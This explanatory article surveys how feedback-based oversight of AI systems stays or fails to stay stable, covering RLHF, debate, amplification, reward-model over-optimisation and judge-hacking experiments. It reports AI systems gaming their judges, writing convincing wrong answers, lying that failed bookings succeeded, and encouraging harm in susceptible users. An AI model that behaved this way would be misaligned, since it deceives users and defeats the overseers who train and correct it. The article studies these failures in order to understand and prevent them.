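# Stability of feedback-based oversight schemes for advanced AI systems

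## What feedback-based oversight is, and what it means for it to be stable

Feedback-based oversight trains or checks an AI system using repeated judgements of its work. A judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) scores the system's output, a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats. Developers rely on it because no formula can grade much of what they want from a model, such as a helpful answer or a well-designed program. Research on *scalable oversight* studies cases where the system is more capable than its judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the question as whether a "bounded overseer" can evaluate and steer such a system with far fewer resources, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

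People cannot reliably score work that they cannot check, but training uses their scores anyway. An undeserved high score does more harm in training than in a one-off exam, because the system learns to produce more of whatever earned it, and that work then receives the same undeserved score again.

Suppose an AI agent submits a change of 10,000 lines, spread over 40 files, to a company's software, and the reviewer has one afternoon. In that time, the reviewer can read the agent's summary, run the tests, look closely at three or four files, and then approve or refuse the change. Such situations are now common. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic calls code review a growing bottleneck, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's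 Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*, and uses Claude to review code that Claude wrote. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes how oversized changes get superficial reviews. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of the changes AI agents proposed in one large body of projects had no record of human review. When people did get involved, they were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

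That becomes a training loop only when a developer counts approvals as evidence of success and trains the next version on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns about this case in particular, where a tired overseer approves quickly and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

### The loop

One round of feedback has four steps.

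1. The *policy* (the model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs) receives a task and produces an output.
2. The *judge* examines the output, perhaps with help, and returns a score, which serves as the reward.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The adjusted policy produces its next output, which meets either the same judge or a new one.

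If $\pi_t$ is the policy at round $t$, $J_t$ is the judge and $U$ is the training algorithm, then $\pi_{t+1} = U(\pi_t, J_t)$. This formula has no term for the real quality of the work, so quality affects training only through its effect on the judge. Anything else that affects the judge, such as length, confidence or a tidy summary, affects training in the same way.

Much depends on what happens to the judge at step 4. It may be a *frozen judge*, which nobody updates while the policy trains against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a small frozen model that votes eight times on each output of a larger model, and the reward is the fraction of favourable votes. Averaging the votes reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes all eight times. Alternatively, the developer may keep retraining the judge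 on fresh human ratings as the policy changes. Over a longer span, one generation's policy can become the next generation's judge, which Kenton and colleagues consider a natural way for AI development to proceed. Some of the judge's errors are then left over from an earlier run of the same loop.

### The main schemes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs. Since they cannot rate everything, the developer usually trains a *reward model*, a network that predicts the score a person would give, and uses it for most of the scoring. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge. Both methods turn human preferences or criteria into a reusable evaluator. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes the need for such an evaluator to open-ended tasks, which often have neither a unique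 right answer nor a mechanical check. Both methods depend on the judge's ability to recognise good work and are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. In the code example, the policy might learn to write summaries that reassure reviewers.

*Debate* adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which is an empirical question. In the code-change example, the critic claims that the fault lies in a certain file, the author defends that file, the critic narrows the claim to one function, and so on, without the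 critic having to explain all 10,000 lines. If every exchange halves the code in dispute, 14 exchanges narrow it to a single line, which the reviewer can read. In the version that Kenton and colleagues train, one model writes a solution and another argues that it is wrong; if the author's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$.

In *consultancy*, the comparison case, one model argues to the judge with no opponent, though the judge may ask questions. Experimenters often assign the consultant's side at random, so it defends the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, regard this as a weak baseline. If debate beats it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

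*Amplification* gives the overseer helpers instead of an opponent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The reviewer of the code change, for example, might ask helpers one question about each of the 40 files and a few more about how the files interact. *Distillation* then trains the model to give the same answers directly, without this slower process, and the improved model serves as the helper in the next round. In both amplification and debate, the system in training has to help its own overseer, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) explains. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these schemes assume a person can judge each subtask correctly,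 but some subtasks of a hard question remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

In *recursive reward modelling*, an agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate outcomes while the user trains a more capable agent $A_k$. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) classes the method as an instance of amplification. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user might have helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. This works only where evaluating a result is easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues assume holds for many tasks. The helpers must also cover everything that matters, because the new agent may arbitrarily change any aspect that nobody assesses. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level.

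### Four meanings of "stable"

A scheme can be stable in one sense and hopeless in another, so it is worth keeping four questions apart.

*Does the judge stay accurate as the policy is optimised against it?* Suppose the reviewer is right about 95 of the 100 code changes that this month's policy writes. Training moves the policy towards changes that the reviewer overrates, so next month's figure may be lower even if the reviewer hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the correlation between verdicts and truth over the course of training, and count a fall in it as reward hacking. Measuring accuracy at a single point can mislead badly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, whose judge believes whatever the model says. Current models mostly argue for the right answer when free to choose, so with them that judge would appear very accurate. But it would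 provide no oversight, and if the models began to lie, nothing in the protocol would discourage them from lying.

Training may never settle on one policy, and may instead drift or go in circles. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, so lying becomes a winning strategy again. Where someone can measure the truth, a developer can track accuracy and keep the most accurate version of the policy. Where no one can, Kenton and colleagues observe, developers must rely on training to converge to a "stable desirable policy". Stability and desirability are separate requirements, because training could also settle on an undesirable policy.

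Leike and colleagues leave open whether, in recursive reward modelling, the mistakes of one generation, $A_{k-1}$, cause larger mistakes in the next, $A_k$, or whether the process damps them. In a toy model, each generation multiplies the error it inherits by $a$ and adds a new error $b$, so that $e_{k+1} = a e_k + b$. If $a$ is one half and $b$ is one percentage point, the error levels off at two points. If $a$ is 1, the error grows by one point every generation, and if $a$ is greater than 1, it grows by more each time. Leike and colleagues would like to argue that each generation is aligned because the one before it was, but this argument can work only if the error stays bounded.

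*Does a conclusion survive small errors in its premises?* This concerns the shape of an argument, and it arises even within a single round. "The change is safe" may rest on 40 claims, one per file. If a reviewer misjudges each file with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest, then at least one of the 40 verdicts is wrong in about a third of all reviews ($1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$), and one unsafe file may be enough to make the whole change unsafe. The claim that most of the files have adequate tests would hardly suffer from the same errors. (ρ-stability is a formal version of this property.)

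### Settling on the wrong answer

A *fixed point* is a state, good or bad, that the next round of feedback leaves unchanged.

Suppose the policy writes two kinds of code change: sound ones with plain descriptions, and subtly flawed ones with well-written summaries. The judge, who cannot read every file, gives the sound ones an average score of 0.6 and the flawed ones 0.8. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of a flawed change by the ratio of the two scores, $0.8/0.6 = 4/3$. If 1% of changes are flawed at the start, half are flawed after 16 rounds and 99% after 32. The average score climbs from 0.60 to 0.80 over the same period, so anyone who watches only the scores sees steady improvement. If the developer brings the flawed share back down to half, another 16 rounds return it to 99%, so the loop is stable, but around a policy that writes almost entirely flawed code.

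If the two scores are swapped, the flawed changes die out at the same speed, by the same arithmetic. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure the gap between the scores with the *agent score difference*, which is the logarithm of the score for arguing truthfully minus the logarithm of the score for arguing falsely. With scores of 0.8 for truth and 0.6 for falsehood, it is about 0.29. In the toy loop, its sign determines which kind of change takes over and its size determines how fast.

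The toy loop has a second fixed point, where no change is flawed, so training has no flawed changes to reward. But a single flawed change is enough to start the takeover. The two fixed points differ in their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting states from which repeated feedback leads to each fixed point. The bad fixed point's basin contains every starting state except the one with no flawed changes.

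If the judge changes too, there can be two basins, and the outcome depends on where the system starts. Suppose sound changes always score 0.7, while flawed changes score $0.5 + 0.4x$, where $x$ is the share of flawed changes in circulation. The score of flawed changes might rise with $x$ because reviewers tire or because the reward model learns from past approvals. The two scores are equal at $x = 0.5$, so flawed changes die out if $x$ starts below 0.5 and take over if it starts above. Two companies with the same models and training rules could then end up with opposite outcomes because one of them began with worse code.

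Adding judges does not necessarily move a bad fixed point. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that judges working without a reference answer share a blind spot wherever verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, and that using larger or more varied judges does not remove it.

Amplification also has fixed points. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). A fixed point is a model that already gives every answer the human would give after consulting it. If the human handles some question by asking the model the same question and copying its reply, then any reply is a fixed point, right or wrong. Christiano and colleagues avoid this in one of their test tasks, finding the shortest path through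 a network. Their procedure also asks the model the same question again, but it compares the reply with a second candidate, sometimes a random one, and checks both against the network's actual links, which brings in facts from outside the model.

For two players the corresponding notion is an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Suppose a judge cannot follow arguments about timing bugs, which show up only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order, and gives the same score whether or not the critic raises one. An author who leaves such a bug in and a critic who doesn't mention it are then in equilibrium, because neither would get a better score if the author fixed the bug or the critic pointed it out.

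Irving and colleagues distinguish two hopes for debate. The first is that both models try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, which depends on the judge. The second is that training finds an equilibrium and stays near it, which depends on both the judge and the learning algorithm. Since no practical system plays perfectly, they also need models that play *near* an equilibrium to be honest, meaning that the models may miss some arguments but don't try to mislead. Irving and colleagues call this last hope "far from a solid argument".

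## Training against a judge that does not change

A frozen judge makes the training loop easier to study because only the policy changes. Every mistake the judge can make is there from the first round, and training affects only how often the policy's outputs trigger those mistakes.

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to optimise against a judge. The policy writes $n$ outputs, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is badly flawed, and that the judge rates this kind of output above everything else. Someone who checks 100 random verdicts has a 90% chance of never seeing the error. But the best of 10 outputs is flawed 1% of the time, the best of 1,000 is flawed 63% of the time, and the best of 10,000 is almost always flawed. The judge is the same in each case, but a larger sample is more likely to contain a flawed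 output, and the developer keeps a flawed output whenever there is one.

Reinforcement learning amplifies errors that the judge accepts by compounding, as in the toy loop with the flawed code changes. An error's frequency relative to good work matters more than its absolute frequency. If a policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes a convincing wrong answer once in 100, a judge that accepts both gives ten of every eleven rewards to wrong answers.

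### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has gone by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained policy and the starting policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's outputs and measured in nats. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

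*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a fixed judge. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels and served as the judges. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, true reward followed $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n sampling and $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce true reward as the policy moves away from its start.

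True reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a height of $\beta$ times that distance, and the gain falls to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance.

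With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. With 60,000 samples, KL is 10 nats and true reward falls to 1.16, a mild loss for about 40 times the sampling. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning does not limit the growth of KL in this way. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes $d$ grow in proportion to the steps. If this pattern and the reward formula for reinforcement learning both held, a run whose true reward peaked at step 100 would lose its whole gain by about step 270.

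Why should true reward fall at all, instead of levelling off? Random noise in the judge is not enough. If a score is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score still brings half a point of real quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs on which the judge learned, where a cue such as length stops tracking quality. One of their riddles asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, by the judge's score, was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the judge scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, while the true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. (At 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole and the true score recovered, so single questions are much messier than the averages.)

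Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it still fit at up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one, though the study tested only two policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

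These are old models, and Gao and colleagues warned that theirs were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. The early square-root rise has held up better, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains it by treating optimisation as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve. The best of $n$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, and $\log n$ is roughly the KL divergence. But a judge that has learned from $M$ comparisons can distinguish only a limited number of draws. The gain in true reward is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

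Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, much smaller judges learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. Extra labelling therefore helps slowly, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected sampled responses and did not train a policy.

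### When the judge never helps

In the curves above, training against the judge helps at first and later does harm. If the judge is a language model that grades answers without seeing the correct one, training against it may not help at all. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained small policies against such judges on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, to find out what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge. Kenton and colleagues, whose single-player baseline collapsed against a weak frozen judge, suggest that it is the gap in capability between policy and judge. It could instead be the quality of the judge, whatever policy it faces.

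Separating the two requires a crossed design, which pairs different judges with policies at similar gaps. Wang used two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion, in 12 combinations with two to four runs each. He trained the policies with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. For each combination, he fixed an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and tracked the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that scored above the threshold. The *fooled fraction* is the rise in that rate divided by the largest rise possible. He measured judge quality before training by the *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

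| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | False-positive rate at start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
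| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
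| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |

Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any combination of policy and judge. The judges' acceptance rate for the same answers rose wherever Wang logged it, for example from 57% to 91% for the smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Under the best judge, accuracy stayed flat while the false-positive rate more than doubled, so the policies made about as many mistakes as before, but these were harder to catch. The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent, confident solutions with one wrong step. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge approved a solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

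To test whether the judge caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's reward had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the recipe may have been too short or too weak for that policy.

Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size alone is a poor guide, because judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ended up with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

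Wang chose two comparisons of speed in advance. In the first, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced the 3-billion Qwen judge, and the 1.5-billion policy faced the 7-billion one. The gap in the judge's favour was larger for the 0.5-billion policy. If the gap determined how quickly a policy fools its judge, that policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5-billion one, but it fooled half of the available share 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison gave a result in the same direction.

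Twelve combinations of judge and policy are still too few to show whether the judge's AUC or Wang's gap better explains the fooled fraction. The gap is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale. Because there are only two policies, the gap is always the AUC minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. The fooled fraction correlates at −0.69 with the AUC and at −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference reaches zero, and even that interval is too narrow because the combinations share judges and policies. The design also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that policy did.

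### Predicting the first loophole

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a simple rule for predicting which of a judge's weaknesses training will find first. The judges in the paper see the correct answer, yet some still accept a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. The policy gains reward from such a weakness only when it produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. A pattern's *exposure* is the rate at which the policy produces it, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of samples per training step.

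With 256 samples per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of outputs and that the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 0.3% of outputs earns fewer than one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second pattern as more dangerous because the judge accepts it more often.

Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant 14 such patterns in a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rotating the doses between runs. They then trained the policy against seven judges, and 12 of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. The judge's overall accuracy was a misleading predictor. Of two related judges facing the same starting policies, the more accurate one was exploited in all three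 runs on hard problems and the other in one. In further runs with predictions recorded beforehand, exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in three of four cases where a rule blocked one pattern, and in all six cases where the policy had learned only two patterns.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which are also where people most want help from a judge. GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group, so a lone success among failures gets a large advantage. An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the answers, but under 0.7 when it accepts two thirds.

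The planting is the main weakness of the study. Before planting, the policy produced any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and the runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exploitation began after a pattern had collected a few hundred rewards, so at natural rates it might take thousands of steps, if that extrapolation holds. Wang's policies needed no planting because the loophole they exploited was ordinary wrong answers. At the starting rates, the smaller policy produced about eight wrong answers in a batch of 64 that looked acceptable even to the best judge. An exposure audit can only cover patterns that someone has listed, and a plausible solution with a slip in it is hard to list as a pattern. Exposure also predicts only the first loophole. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

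### When the judge is a person

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens when the judges are people. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and asked people to grade the answers from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from models of human preference, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to grade each answer. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to resemble the evaluators' own checks. The evaluators were 10 students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

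| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often.

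This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. The human measurements may still accurately describe how those particular models affected those evaluators. But they no longer establish that ordinary RLHF produces such models, so the table above shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

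Carroll accepts that the underlying problem is real, and co-led an earlier experiment on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeating the cycle until the ratings levelled off. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the models had already had safety training. A booking assistant learned to say that a booking had gone through when its tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

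Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. This resembles the case of the rare false positive, except that here a small share of the judges is unreliable. Even when 98% of raters are sound, a policy can learn to exploit the rest, because it earns more reward by treating the two groups differently than by treating everyone the same way. Paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

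Neither of the remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to fix the therapy chatbot's behavior, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

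The users in this study were language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Other evidence still points the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of top ratings by 48%, to more than 80% of responses, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common in a marketplace test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users so much that it had become unreliable.

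### Nobody can see the peak

Each of these experiments could show the judge's score diverging from quality because the researchers had a separate measure that they treated as the truth, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a larger reward model. Without one, a developer sees only the judge's score, which keeps rising after true quality peaks. In the best-of-n example above, moving from 1,400 to 60,000 samples lowers true reward by 7% but would raise the judge's score by about a quarter, since Gao and colleagues found that this score grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

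A developer who keeps the version with the highest reward therefore picks a policy from past the peak. Williams and colleagues selected their final models this way, reasoning that a developer would do the same. Wen and colleagues point out that checking a few outputs by hand does not solve the problem, because the same answers can mislead developers too.

Instead of retraining the judge, a developer could stop training at a fixed KL divergence. But calculating the right limit from the 2022 curves requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which nobody can fit without true rewards. The formula of Aouad and colleagues gives the rate at which the KL budget should grow with the data, but does not give its absolute size. Gao and colleagues add that a limit found for one training method does not carry over to another, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

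The remaining option is to get some ground truth by paying experts to check a sample of outputs without a time limit. The sample has to be large. With Wang's 200 held-out problems, the standard error on accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points, so a real change of three points could not be distinguished from noise. Reducing the standard error to one point at an accuracy of 60% takes about 2,400 checked answers, and each new version of the policy needs a fresh set.

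## Updating the judge as the system changes

A frozen judge fails largely because the policy moves towards outputs that the judge was never trained to score. The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the judge on new verdicts about the policy's current outputs, and to train the policy against each new version. But each new judge also changes what the policy learns next, so developers must keep retraining the judge on outputs that the previous version rewarded.

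### One round of iterated RLHF

This cycle, called *iterated RLHF*, is common in industry. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed it over four rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons.
3. The developer trains a policy against the new reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

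In the second step, the developer can discard the comparisons from earlier rounds, pool them all with the new ones, or draw a sample of fixed size from every round. The developer can also combine the old and new reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest one. In the third step, training can continue from the last round's policy, restart from the base policy (the model before any RLHF), or start somewhere in between.

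Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled 1,000 comparisons per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every method eight times.

In the first round, true reward dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base kept a positive true reward at that distance, regardless of how the developer handled the old data. The judge's scores had also come closer to the true ones. Most of this improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

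Pooling all the comparisons worked best, partly because the pooled judge had 4,000 comparisons by round four and the others had 1,000. But fresh data also helps, since a judge trained on only the latest 1,000 did much better than the first-round judge, which had just as many. Pooling makes each round of judge training longer than the last, so over four rounds the judges train on a total of 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000. Combining old and new reward models was not a good substitute for pooling at 70 million parameters, but it came close at 160 million.

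The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. If a policy continued from the previous round and over-optimised again in round two, its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even with a newer judge, because its outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but didn't rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the base policy was the most robust choice, but it discards the previous round's training, so the policy can improve only as much as one round allows.

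The main limitation is that the stand-in labeller was right by definition. But a human reviewer who misses a subtle flaw in one code change will probably miss a similar flaw in the next batch. Retraining on the reviewer's labels then teaches the judge to reproduce that mistake more precisely.

### One exploit replaces another

A developer who knows which habits the policy has exploited could retrain the judge on those habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this with a 35-billion-parameter model that wrote replies as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. During training, the reward model's score kept rising, while the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about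 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In a second task, creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic".

The researchers then built about 15,000 comparisons in which a reply showing at least one exploited habit lost to a good reply showing none. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A policy trained against the new judge went through the same rise and fall, with mostly different habits. The judge's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it didn't reveal either problem. No psychologist labelled the new pairs. The researchers used the old reward model and a language model's checks to pick the winning replies, which makes this a weaker test than one using new human verdicts.

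Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent outputs and could add one habit to a penalty list if the reward model seemed to favour it. A second model checked every reply and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each listed habit it found. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. This method cuts the judge's lag from a whole round to a few steps, but a habit must still appear in the outputs, and a model must recognise it as a fault, before it can be penalised. The most common habits persisted at low rates to the end of training.

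The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this general approach evaluator–policy co-evolution. It warns that the evaluator and policy can also converge on a new form of reward hacking that is better hidden.

### When retraining converges

The theory of *performative prediction*, which deals with predictions that change what they predict, addresses whether the judge ever catches up with the system. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Wolf and colleagues point out that a reward model is in the same position, because it shapes the policy whose outputs it scores next.

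Let $\theta$ be the judge's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that appear once a policy has trained against that judge. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A judge is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same judge. It is then a fixed point in the sense used earlier, with $\theta = G(\theta)$. The convergence theorem needs three assumptions.

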